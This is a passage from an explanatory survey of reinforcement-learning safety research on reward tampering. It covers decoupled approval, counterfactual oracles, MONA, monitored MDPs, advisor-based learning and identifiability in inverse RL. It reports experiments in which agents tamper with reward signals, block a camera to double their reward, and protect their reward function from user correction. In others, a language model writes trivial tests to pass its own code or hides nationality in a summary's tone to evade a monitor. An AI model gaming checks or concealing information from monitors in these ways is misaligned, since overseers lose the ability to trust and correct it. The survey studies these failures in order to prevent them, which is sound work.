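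A second task showed that decoupling is unnecessary when the supervisor has learned to disapprove of tampering. The supervisor in the apple task had not taken tampering into account. In the second task, the agent had to collect some objects and avoid others. With standard learning, it tampered in 68 percent of episodes, while all the approval agents tampered in 1 to 3 percent, with or without decoupling.

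In both tasks the supervisor was a neural network that Uesato and colleagues had already trained on the same task with secure access to the true rewards, so it could rate any action accurately. Its ratings guided most of the agents through about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. People may also find decoupled questions harder to answer, because they have to imagine what would have followed an action the agent did not take. Other approval methods have needed far less feedback. Uesato and colleagues cite work in which agents learned Atari Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from under 15 minutes of human ratings.

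Decoupled approval thus protects accurate ratings from being corrupted before they reach the agent, but if the supervisor prefers the wrong action, the agent will learn to prefer it too.

### Answers that nobody reads

Decoupling can also help with systems that answer questions. Suppose such a system, an *oracle*, earns reward for correctly predicting whether a bank will fail. If it predicts failure, customers who read the prediction may withdraw their money and cause the failure. The oracle then earns reward for answers that bring about the events they describe.

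In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that a separate mechanism sometimes hides the answer from everyone, and the oracle optimises its answer for those occasions. In the bank example, it would have to predict what happens when customers have not read its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a diagram of causes and effects to show that the motive disappears because what happens after people read an answer has no effect on the oracle's reward.

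In decoupled approval, the agent's action can still corrupt the answer, but it corrupts all answers equally. The counterfactual oracle avoids this corruption by never learning from an answer that people have read. This wastes most of the data. If the mechanism hides 1 answer in 100, the oracle can learn from only 1 question in 100. The published answers can also turn out false, because people act on them. This helps if the oracle is meant to give warnings, since someone may prevent a bank failure that it predicts. But it is a drawback for anyone who wants to know what will happen after the prediction is published.

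### Judging the future by the present reward function

Another approach changes how the agent evaluates its plans. Suppose the house robot could rewrite the program that calculates its reward to always return 1. A robot that maximises future observed reward would do so. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) describes an alternative called *current-reward-function optimisation*, which it traces to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite themselves. The robot predicts what would happen after the rewrite, but scores that future with the program it has now. It predicts that it would then do no work in the kitchen, so the plan gets a low score.

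If an agent expects to follow whatever reward function it has later, it has a reason to protect its present one. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, the best plan for such an agent is to avoid both the user and the reward function's settings and keep gathering rocks. If the reward function was wrong, the user then cannot correct it. A variant of this agent plans as if the present function will always apply, so it has no reason to protect that function.

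Neither version helps the agent discover that its current reward function is wrong. The racing boat would still circle the lagoon, because its score counter already rewards the loop. Uesato and colleagues describe an implementation in which the agent learns a model of its environment and a reward function from past observations, then plans entirely inside the model. Imagined actions cannot tamper with anything real, but if the past observations include the reading of 1 from the shower, the learned reward function may repeat the error.

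### Approval without decoupling in language models

In REALab, short-sighted learning from approval prevented most of the tampering even without decoupling. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests that part of the method, under the name "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", on language models. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a later one and neither would earn the high reward alone.

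Ordinary training rewards each action for everything that follows. MONA rewards action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ only with

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent still gets feedback about the action it has taken, so its questions are not decoupled. Instead, the overseer must judge the action without seeing what it leads to. An agent that prepares a trick at step 1 gains nothing for this from the reward at step 2. It can still gain by making the action look good to the overseer at step 1, and MONA offers no protection against that.

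Farquhar and colleagues had a Gemini 1.5 Flash model write ten tests for a programming problem and then write a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, so its programs passed them easily. It earned high observed rewards, but its programs did badly on held-out tests. With MONA and the same feedback, the model earned lower observed rewards, but its programs did better on the held-out tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had lowered the model's starting ability by telling it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions.

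In the second test, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow did so 70 percent of the time. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher whose income barely exceeded her expenses, it wrote a favourable summary. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it emphasised how little money she had left. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its results.

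The monitor contributed little to this outcome. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed its sign, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and got much the same results. They think the model was already reluctant to mention it. The difference between the two methods therefore came from the short-sighted training, and the experiment provides little evidence about how good the approval has to be.

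The third test was a small grid in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent can block the camera with one box, then push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice. Agents that planned further ahead learned to do this, while the MONA agent did not. The approval in this test was calculated from how well each move served the intended behaviour. When the approval was noisier, the agent had to plan further ahead to complete the task, but there was still a range of planning lengths at which it succeeded without blocking the camera.

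### How to produce the approval

An obvious way to automate approval is to have another model finish the task and see how well it does. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications, using a model they kept fixed during training. The agent still put nationality into the tone of its summary, and the fixed model responded to that tone when deciding. Its reward again depended on what happened after its action, even though the agent had not coordinated with its future self.

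Overseers could also produce approval in other ways. The safest is to predict how they would finish the task themselves and approve only actions that would help them do so. This limits the agent to plans that the overseers could carry out. A less restrictive option is to predict how useful an action will be to the agent, which is easier than making the plan. Overseers could also consult a prediction market, but its traders might notice the hidden nationality, expect a high reward and bid up the approval without explaining why. At the other extreme, overseers let the task run to completion and base the approval on the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

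The safer choices reduce performance. A MONA agent will usually get less observed reward than one trained in the ordinary way, and it may miss good plans that its overseers cannot understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. MONA would probably not have found it. Farquhar and colleagues judged that developers did not need the method for AI systems in early 2025.

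MONA also cannot prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the programming test, the model could have written a program that only listed the expected outputs. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate, and it is unclear how small they would need to be for a very capable agent.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026), an independent researcher, tested what happens when the approval is learned. Heath first checked the original results for the camera grid from the published data. An ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5 percent of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. With MONA and exact approval, the figures were 0 and 99.9 percent. Heath then replaced the exact approval with the difference between the outputs of two simple classifiers trained on examples. One estimated the probability of intended behaviour, and the other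 estimated the probability of blocking the camera.

In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 percent of episodes. It usually failed to get even one box into the hole, so it had little opportunity to cheat. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of Heath's settings had only one run. Longer training might have taught the agent either to do the task or to block the camera.

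## Paying to observe the reward

Having an overseer rate every action takes time and money. The owner of a robot that waters houseplants is out for most of the day, and few owners would want to install a sensor next to every plant. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that see their reward only some of the time but can often act to see more of it. The reward exists at every step, even when the agent doesn't see it. If the robot spills water while its owner is at work, the spill is just as bad, but the robot gets no feedback about it.

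### The environment and the monitor

Their model joins two decision processes. The *environment* is the task itself, with states, actions and rewards like those of the robot's house. The *monitor* has its own states and actions, and it determines whether the agent sees the environment's reward. At each step the agent observes both states, $s^e$ and $s^m$, and chooses an action for each process, $a^e$ and $a^m$. This produces an environment reward $r^e$ and a monitor reward $r^m$. The agent always sees $r^m$, but in place of $r^e$ it sees

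$$\hat r^e \sim \mathcal M(r^e, s^m, a^m),$$

which is either a number or the symbol $\bot$, meaning "unobservable". Its goal is still to maximise the discounted sum of $r^e + r^m$.

Suppose a button switches monitoring on and off. While the monitor is on, the agent sees every environment reward but receives a monitor reward of $r^m = -0.2$ per step. While it is off, $r^m = 0$ and the agent sees only $\bot$ in place of the environment reward. The agent has to keep the monitor on for a while to learn the task, but should then leave it off, because it earns the same environment reward without seeing it.

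The monitor's next state can depend on what the agent does in the environment. For example, a sensor may work only when the robot is nearby. But the environment reward never depends on the monitor, so what the robot learns about spills while its owner is home still holds when the owner is out.

An agent should treat a missing reward, $\bot$, differently from a reward of 0. A robot that treated $\bot$ as 0 would conclude that spilling water is harmless when nobody is watching, and that breaking the sensor is a good way to avoid punishment. In a small example from Parisi and colleagues, the best route has a total reward of 0, but an agent that treats $\bot$ as 0 prefers a worse route. The worse route seems to have a total reward of 2 because the agent avoids observing the steps with negative rewards.

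The guarantees for these methods assume a *truthful* monitor, which shows either the correct reward or nothing. A monitor that showed false numbers would bring back reward corruption.

### What a look is worth

In the simplest version of the problem, called *active reinforcement learning*, the agent pays a fixed *query cost* $c$ each time it wants to see a reward. The central question in *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) is the long-run value of information about rewards.

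Suppose one action always pays 0.5. Another pays either 0 or 1, with equal odds, and always pays the same amount. The agent has $T$ steps and can see what the second action pays only for a fee of $c$. If it always takes the known action, it collects $0.5T$. Alternatively, it can try the unknown action once and pay to see the result. That step also pays 0.5 on average, minus the fee. Afterwards the agent takes whichever action is better. This pays 1 half the time and 0.5 half the time, or 0.75 on average. The expected gain from looking is

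$$\big(0.5 - c + 0.75(T-1)\big) - 0.5T = 0.25(T-1) - c.$$

With $T = 21$, looking is worthwhile if $c$ is below 5, which is ten times the known action's reward per step. With an infinite horizon and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is 2.25, because all later steps together count as much as 9 undiscounted steps.

An unreliable monitor reduces the value of looking. If the agent pays the fee $c$ but sees the reward only with probability $\rho$, one attempt gains $0.25\rho(T-1) - c$. For a fee of 1, looking is worthwhile if $T$ is more than 5 when the monitor always works, but $T$ must be more than 81 when it works 5 percent of the time.

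Deciding whether to pay for an observation is harder when rewards are random, because one observation may be worthless even when several together are valuable. Suppose the unknown action pays 1 with a probability of either 0.6 or 0.2, and the agent considers both equally likely. The agent then expects 0.4 from this action, less than the known action's 0.5. If it observes a 1, its estimate rises to exactly 0.5, which gives it no reason to switch. A second 1 raises the estimate to 0.56, and the agent should switch. An agent that valued each observation separately would never pay for the first one, no matter how small the fee or how many choices remained.

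Krueger and colleagues note that the exact value of observing a reward is intractable to compute even in *bandits*, which are problems with several actions but only one state, so they propose and test rules of thumb. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, relate the problem to a larger decision process in which the agent's beliefs are part of the state. Paying to observe a reward is then an action that leads to a better-informed state, and the agent can plan for it like any other action. In one of their examples, every reward affects the first decision, so the agent should observe all of them.

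### When the best policy can be learned

Paying to observe does not help if the monitor never shows a reward that affects which policy is best. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) classifies problems by the reward functions that remain possible after the agent has seen everything it can see. A problem is *solvable* if some policy is best for all of these reward functions, and *unsolvable* if no policy is. A problem is *hopeless* if every policy is best for at least one of these functions, as when the monitor never shows any reward.

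By this definition, a problem can be solvable even if some rewards stay hidden. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the kitchen's reward is 1, the robot can stay in the kitchen without knowing the attic's reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a problem is unsolvable if there is even one reward the agent can never observe.

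For unsolvable problems, they look for the *minimax-optimal* policy, which is the best policy if every reward the agent can never observe has the lowest possible value. In their example, going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent never sees which. The minimax-optimal policy is to go up, even if the treasure is on the left. Similarly, if the house robot's sensor went blank in the shower instead of showing 1, the robot would count the shower as worth 0 and go to the kitchen.

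This policy guarantees the most reward, but it does not minimise worst-case regret. Suppose the hall gives a reward of 0.1 per step and the only other room gives an unobservable reward between 0 and 1. A minimax-optimal robot stays in the hall and may miss out on 0.9 per step. If it divided its time equally between the two rooms, it would miss out on at most 0.45 per step, but it might receive only 0.05.

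### Why optimism fails

Many learning agents explore by *optimism*, which means they assume an action gives a high reward until experience shows otherwise. If the reward is disappointing, the agent lowers its estimate and tries something else. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses a corridor to show how this fails when rewards are hidden. A small coin is at the left end and a large coin is at the right end, and the agent starts next to the small one. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button, which incurs a penalty.

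Suppose the small coin is worth 0.1 and is one step away, while the large coin is worth 1 and is four steps away. Monitoring carries a penalty of 0.2 per step, the discount factor is 0.9, and each run, or *episode*, ends when the agent takes a coin. An optimistic agent initially assumes that both coins are worth 1.

| Plan | Value the agent expects | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Small coin, monitor off | 1 | 0.1 |
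| Small coin, monitor on | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Large coin, monitor off | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Large coin, monitor on | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The agent takes the small coin with the monitor off, so it doesn't observe the reward. Its estimate of the coin's value stays at 1, and it does the same in every later episode. Turning the monitor on for a single trip to the small coin would subtract 0.2 from its reward and reveal that the coin is worth only 0.1. The agent would then choose the large coin and gain 0.63 in every later episode.

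The agent never takes that trip because pressing the button is not part of the best plan in any environment it considers possible. The coins are worth the same with the monitor on or off, so pressing the button only reduces the agent's total reward. *Posterior sampling*, in which the agent picks a plausible environment at random and follows the best policy for it, fails for the same reason. The agent could replace missing rewards with estimates, but it can't learn accurate estimates without seeing some rewards. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states may help, but the agent stops exploring too early if the bonus fades too quickly, and explores for too long if the bonus is too large.

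### Exploring without looking at rewards

Parisi and colleagues solve this by separating exploration from the estimated rewards. The agent counts how often it has tried each combination of state and action, including the monitor's states and actions. Let $N_t(s,a)$ be this count at step $t$. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It chooses the least-tried combination as its goal, breaking ties in a fixed order.
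2. It divides $\log t$ by the goal's count.
3. If the result is above a threshold $\bar\beta$, it heads for the goal. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimated value.

Taking a coin with the monitor on is one of these combinations, so the agent eventually tries it, however bad it looks.

To navigate, the agent learns a *successor function* for each goal, which predicts how often it will reach that goal, with later visits discounted. This works like Q-learning with an artificial reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. The agent can always calculate this reward because it knows where it is and what it did, so hidden rewards cannot mislead its exploration.

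The agent tries every combination without limit, but the share of time it spends exploring shrinks to zero. If there are $K$ combinations, and the agent can reach any of them from anywhere in at most $D$ steps on average, the expected share up to step $t$ is below

$$\frac{K D}{t}\left(1 + \frac{\log t}{\bar\beta}\right).$$

With $K = 20$, $D = 10$ and a threshold of 1, this is 20 percent after 10,000 steps and 0.3 percent after a million. Parisi and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour converges to the best policy if the monitor is truthful and can show every environment reward in at least some circumstances, and if the environment has no traps.

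The method's test environments were small grids, some with quicksand or toxic clouds, and River Swim, a row of cells where a current pushes the agent away from the larger reward. One monitor hid half of the non-zero rewards at random. The others imposed a penalty of 0.2 at a time. Depending on the monitor, the agent had to ask to observe the reward, press a button, find the one available expert, or perform a correct sequence of monitor actions.

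Over 100 runs per setting, only the new method, out of six, learned the best policy in the vast majority of runs in every environment with every monitor. Optimism did very well when all rewards were visible and actions had predictable results, but hiding rewards at random was enough to make it settle on worse policies.

These scores come from periodic tests of the agent's best policy so far, so they leave out the reward the agent loses while exploring. That loss could be large, because the method tries everything about equally often, including walking into toxic clouds that each carry a penalty of 10.

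### Planning which rewards to observe

Kazemipour and colleagues' agent explores more selectively. It builds a model of the environment and the monitor, with separate estimates of the environment reward, the monitor reward and the transitions. It adds a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ to each estimate, where $N$ is the number of observations. For the environment reward, $N$ counts only the times the agent observed the reward.

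If some rewards are never observable, their bonuses never shrink, and an optimistic agent would chase them forever. If the agent assumed the worst about every reward it had not yet seen, it might never look. It therefore alternates between two kinds of episode:

- In an *optimise* episode, it follows the policy that looks best, but gives the lowest possible value to any reward it has never seen.
- In an *observe* episode, it ignores the task and tries to see rewards it has never seen before.

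The agent gradually tries less often to observe rewards that stay hidden. After $n$ failed attempts to see a reward, it assumes the chance of success is at most $1 - e^{-\beta/n}$, where $\beta$ sets how cautious this estimate is. With $\beta = 3$, the limit is 26 percent after 10 attempts and 3 percent after 100. In practice, the number of observe episodes grows with the logarithm of the total number of episodes, so observe episodes become rare.

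Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-optimal value at all but a limited number of steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that number is at most

$$\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A| H}{\varepsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^5 \rho},$$

where $H$ is the maximum length of an episode and $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. A monitor that works 5 percent of the time therefore makes the bound 20 times as large as a reliable one. They also show, for a simpler problem with one state, that no algorithm can do much better in this respect. The bound is far too loose to be a practical guide. With $\gamma = 0.99$, as in their experiments, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^5$ alone is 10 billion, and they tuned the bonuses by hand.

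In the Bottleneck grid, the agent can finish at gold bars, for a reward of 0.1, or at a treasure chest, for a reward of 1. A snake gives a reward of -10, as do several cells whose rewards the monitor never shows. A button turns the monitor on and off, and each step with it on subtracts 0.2 from the agent's reward. The new agent learned to switch the monitor off, avoid the snake and the hidden cells, and go to the chest.

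The agent using the 2024 method kept visiting the hidden cells because its estimates of their rewards started out random and were never corrected. Kazemipour and colleagues note that low starting estimates would eventually fix this. The test also favored a pessimistic agent because the hidden cells had the lowest possible reward, and the new agent would have missed the treasure if it had been in one of them.

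When the monitor worked only 5 percent of the time, the agent still found the minimax-optimal policy, but more slowly. It needed about 30 percent fewer steps if it knew in advance how the monitor worked. On 48 benchmarks from the 2024 work, it beat the earlier method on 43 and roughly matched it on the other five.

### From watched to unwatched places

These methods store a separate estimate for every state, so they can't apply what the robot learned about a spill in the kitchen to a spill in the bedroom. Mohammedalamen and Bowling use neural networks, which can generalise between similar states. In their test, a robot waters eight plants on a grid of 100 cells. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one and loses 0.2 for pouring water on the floor. The task has more than $10^{21}$ possible states, far too many for a table. One network learns to predict the environment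 reward from the steps where the robot saw it. A second network learns which actions to take, using those predictions in place of the rewards.

When the robot could ask to see a step's reward for a penalty of 0.2, it quickly learned to water the plants properly and stopped asking. A second robot, which treated missing rewards as 0, kept asking at every step because watering a dry plant seemed to earn 0.8 when it asked and 0 when it didn't. A third robot learned only from the steps where it saw the reward, and it asked whenever it watered a plant.

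In the next test, the monitor always worked in the left half of the room and never in the right. This problem is formally unsolvable, but the robot watered the plants almost equally well in both halves. It succeeded because the network treated plants on the right like plants on the left, although the data did not establish that they were alike. If the plants on the right had been plastic, the robot would have received the same rewards on the left and would have watered the plastic plants too.

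Mohammedalamen and Bowling then put cacti in the right half only, where watering one reduced the reward by 1. The cacti looked different from the other plants, but the robot watered them about as often as the others. They call this *overgeneralisation* and measure it as the ratio of the reward network's mean squared error where rewards are hidden to its mean squared error where they are visible. The ratio was 1.004 without cacti and over 2 billion with them. The second ratio is so large mainly because the error was almost zero in the left half, where rewards were visible, so an agent that checked its reward predictions only there would have found them nearly perfect.

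One remedy is to train many reward networks from different random starting points and see where they disagree. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500. At each update they drew ten at random and improved the policy using the one or five that scored it lowest. They tested this in a garden with cacti in both halves and unfamiliar plants only on the right.

With ordinary training, the robot watered one unfamiliar plant about 4 times per episode, compared with 3.3 times for the ordinary plants on the left. The unfamiliar plant's description was the exact opposite of a cactus's, which probably made it look especially good to water. The cautious policies watered it about 80 percent less often and watered ordinary plants 16 to 30 percent more often. Using the single worst network instead of the worst five made little difference for this plant.

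These figures measure waterings rather than true reward, so they show that the robot became more careful with unfamiliar plants, but not how much reward it gained. The method also depends on disagreement between the networks. If they all make the same mistake about a plant, even the worst of their predictions won't reveal the risk.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Observing a reward does not undo the action that led to it. The rule to visit the least-tried combination would eventually send the house robot down the stairs, where it would be stuck. The 2024 guarantee covers only environments without such traps.

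*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) allows traps but gives the agent an advisor. At each step, the agent either acts or lets the advisor act and watches. This differs from decoupled approval, where the supervisor only rates actions. In Kosoy's model, the agent sees the reward. In an earlier version, only the advisor saw it, but the advisor had to choose the best action more often than any other.

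Kosoy's assumptions about the advisor depend on how much a mistake matters over a long future. Multiplying the total discounted reward by $1-\gamma$ turns it into a weighted average per step. With $\gamma = 0.999$, losing ten steps of work in the kitchen lowers this average by about 0.009, and the loss shrinks towards zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Falling down the stairs and never getting up lowers it by 0.9, however long the future is. An advisor is *sane* if it meets two conditions in every state:

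- It never takes a catastrophic action, meaning one whose effect on the average does not shrink to zero.
- With probability greater than some $\varepsilon$, it takes a nearly optimal action, meaning one that costs almost nothing even in total reward when the future is long.

The advisor can therefore waste a lot of time, as long as it avoids disasters and sometimes does the right thing.

The agent starts with a finite list of possible environments and knows how the advisor would behave in each. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. Before taking an action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action in every environment still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because a sane advisor never takes a catastrophic one. If no action passes this check, the agent delegates to the advisor.

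Suppose the robot faces two doors and knows that one leads to the stairs, but not which one. It delegates to the advisor, who goes through the left door. A sane advisor would not have done so if the stairs were there, so the robot can rule out the left door as the one leading to the stairs.

The agent delegates only when the environments on its list differ in what the advisor might do, so watching the advisor tends to rule some of them out. This limits how often the agent needs to delegate. With five possible environments, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a future of about 100 million steps, Kosoy's bound gives at most about 4,200 delegations on average, apart from a small chance that the agent discards the correct environment. If each delegation took a minute of someone's time, the total would be about 70 hours.

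Kosoy proves that the agent's regret, measured as a loss in average reward, is at most proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. Over a future of $n = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, total regret therefore grows no faster than $n^{3/4}$. When $n$ rises from 10,000 to 100 million, the bound on regret per step falls to a tenth. The agent achieves this in a single run, without resets. One step of the proof discards states that the agent cannot reach from its starting point. In a comment on the post, Michael Cohen suspected that this step limits the result to environments without traps, but the trap at the bottom of the stairs is reachable, so it stays in the model.

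The same bound holds when some states are corrupt, so that neither the reward nor the advisor is reliable there. The agent must start in an uncorrupted state, and the advisor must be sane in all such states and never leave them for a corrupt one. Staying in uncorrupted states must also mean giving up almost no reward, and all the environments on the agent's list must have the same rewards in those states. If the house robot's advisor never steps into the shower, the robot will almost certainly stay out too. It never learns the shower's true reward, but it doesn't need to, because it can do its job without going there. The learnability theorem of Everitt and colleagues required reports about the shower from other rooms, while this result relies on an advisor who avoids the shower.

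Kosoy concedes that these requirements are unrealistic for people. The advisor must already avoid every catastrophe, but people may want an AI system to prevent disasters they can't prevent themselves. The agent must also know in advance how the advisor would behave in each possible environment, or it couldn't interpret the advisor's choice of door.

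## What demonstrations and comparisons determine

Like Kosoy's robot, an agent that learns a reward from someone's behaviour must already know how that person makes choices. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses a record of what someone did to infer which rewards would explain it. In a related method, people compare finished attempts at a task. Neither kind of evidence passes through the robot's reward sensor, so a short circuit there doesn't affect it. But several reward functions can fit the evidence equally well, however much of it there is.

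### Demonstrations by a noisily optimal person

A person who always takes the best action reveals little about the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a constant reward makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Researchers therefore often assume that the person is *noisily optimal*, meaning they choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones. How often they choose a worse action shows how much better the alternative is.

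Let $R(s,a)$ be the reward for action $a$ in state $s$. The person's total value for that action, $Q(s,a)$, includes the discounted value $V$ of wherever it leads:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

They choose action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}} = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}.$$

An action whose total value is 1 higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as likely. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that two assumptions lead to these formulas. Machine learning researchers assume that the person gets a bonus for varying their actions. Economists assume that a random amount is added to each option's value at each choice, and that the person knows this amount but the observer doesn't. The observer cannot tell from the person's actions which assumption is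 right.

Now give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and change the reward to

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This change is called *potential shaping*. To see its effect, suppose that it lowers all values in state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, so that $Q' = Q - \Phi$ and $V' = V - \Phi$. Substituting these into the first equation gives

$$R'(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(V(s') - \Phi(s')\big) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

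The potentials of the next states cancel, so the new values satisfy the equation, which Kang proves has only one solution. All actions in a state lose the same amount, so their probabilities don't change and nobody can distinguish $R'$ from $R$ by watching this person.

Cao and colleagues also prove the converse, that every reward function that fits the behaviour differs from the true one by potential shaping. Counting unknowns makes this plausible. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. That leaves $n$ unknowns, one potential for each state.

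### Two rooms and two reward functions

Suppose the robot watches its owner in a house with only a hall and a kitchen. In each room the owner can stay or walk to the other room. Walking to the kitchen is tiring and has a reward of −1, staying in the kitchen has a reward of 1, and the other two actions have a reward of 0. The owner's discount factor is 0.9. The table also gives a second reward function that fits the owner's behaviour, and the choices of a guest who has the owner's true rewards but a discount factor of 0.

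| Action | True reward | Alternative reward | How often the owner chooses it | How often the guest chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall: stay | 0 | −0.93 | 40% | 73% |
| Hall: walk to kitchen | −1 | −0.50 | 60% | 27% |
| Kitchen: stay | 1 | −0.08 | 92% | 73% |
| Kitchen: walk to hall | 0 | −2.51 | 8% | 27% |

The alternative reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the owner chooses it. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that this reward always fits the owner's choices. Under it, the owner would have no reason to look ahead. The true reward makes walking to the kitchen a sacrifice the owner accepts in order to be there later, while the alternative gives the walk itself a higher reward than staying in the hall.

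### Choosing between the candidates

One remedy is a *normalisation*, which fixes the reward of one action in every state in advance. Suppose the robot knows that staying in the hall and walking back to the hall are both worth 0. Staying in the hall leads back to the hall, so the equations above give

$$V(\text{hall}) = 0.9\,V(\text{hall}) - \log 0.396,$$

and hence $V(\text{hall}) = 9.27$. The same calculation for walking back to the hall gives a value of 10.85 for the kitchen. With both values, the robot can calculate the two remaining rewards, −1 and 1.

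Kang credits this method to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. In a well-known economic model of bus maintenance, replacing the engine is the action with the known payoff. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the method to cases where the observer knows only the average reward of several actions in each state, for instance from a separate dataset that includes rewards. If the assumed value is wrong, the calculation still returns a reward function that explains the owner's behaviour perfectly, so checking the fit won't reveal the error.

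Observing a second person can replace the normalisation. The guest does not look ahead, so their choices depend only on immediate rewards. From the hall, they choose the kitchen 27 percent of the time, so the immediate reward for walking there is 1 less than for staying. The owner chooses it 60 percent of the time. In log-odds, the owner's preference for the kitchen is 1.42 higher than the guest's. This difference must be 0.9 times the extra value of being in the kitchen rather than the hall, so that extra value is 1.58. Together with the owner's choice probabilities, this determines all four rewards up to a shared additive constant, which does not affect behaviour. The guest's choices rule out the alternative reward, under which the guest would behave exactly like the owner.

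Cao and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 10 states, 5 actions and randomly generated rewards. They first gave their program the exact policy of one expert with a discount factor of 0.95. The program found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but differed from the true ones. When they added the policy of a second expert with a discount factor of 0.25, the program recovered the true rewards up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

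It may be hard to find people who have the same rewards but different, known discount factors. Van der Laan and colleagues note that estimating a discount factor from choices requires further assumptions. It may be easier to watch one person in two environments. If the kitchen door jams half the time in another house, that person will try it less often there, and the size of the drop shows how much they value getting through.

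Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test for whether two experts are enough. Let $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ be the tables of transition probabilities for action $a$ in the two environments, and $I$ the identity matrix. The experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when

$$\text{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n - 1.$$

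The unknowns are the $n$ state values of each expert, $2n$ in all, and the rank is the number of independent facts about them that the experts' choices provide. The constant always leaves one unknown, so the required rank is $2n - 1$, which is 3 in the two-room house. The owner and the guest together meet this condition, and so does the owner alone when observed with a working door and with a jamming one.

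In practice, the test is sensitive to small errors in the estimated transition probabilities, which can change the rank. Even when the condition holds exactly, the calculation can greatly magnify errors in the estimated policies if the two environments are nearly identical.

Sometimes no number of experts is enough to determine the reward. Suppose the state includes the weather. Adding 5 to every reward on rainy days changes no one's behaviour in any house, because no action makes rain more or less likely. Rolland and colleagues prove that this ambiguity remains whenever part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the person's actions. It matters only when the robot gets a choice that its owner never had, such as moving to a drier town.

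Restricting the possible rewards can also help. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, there are fewer unknowns. If it depends only on the state, one expert can be enough, under the same condition on the transitions that makes two discount factors enough. But the reward in the two-room house doesn't depend only on the state, because the effort of walking depends on the action.

### Comparing whole trajectories

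A *trajectory* is a complete run of states and actions, and its *return* $G$ is its total discounted reward. In the usual model of comparisons, a person prefers trajectory 2 to trajectory 1 with probability

$$P(2 \succ 1) = \frac{e^{\beta G_2}}{e^{\beta G_1} + e^{\beta G_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (G_2 - G_1)}}.$$

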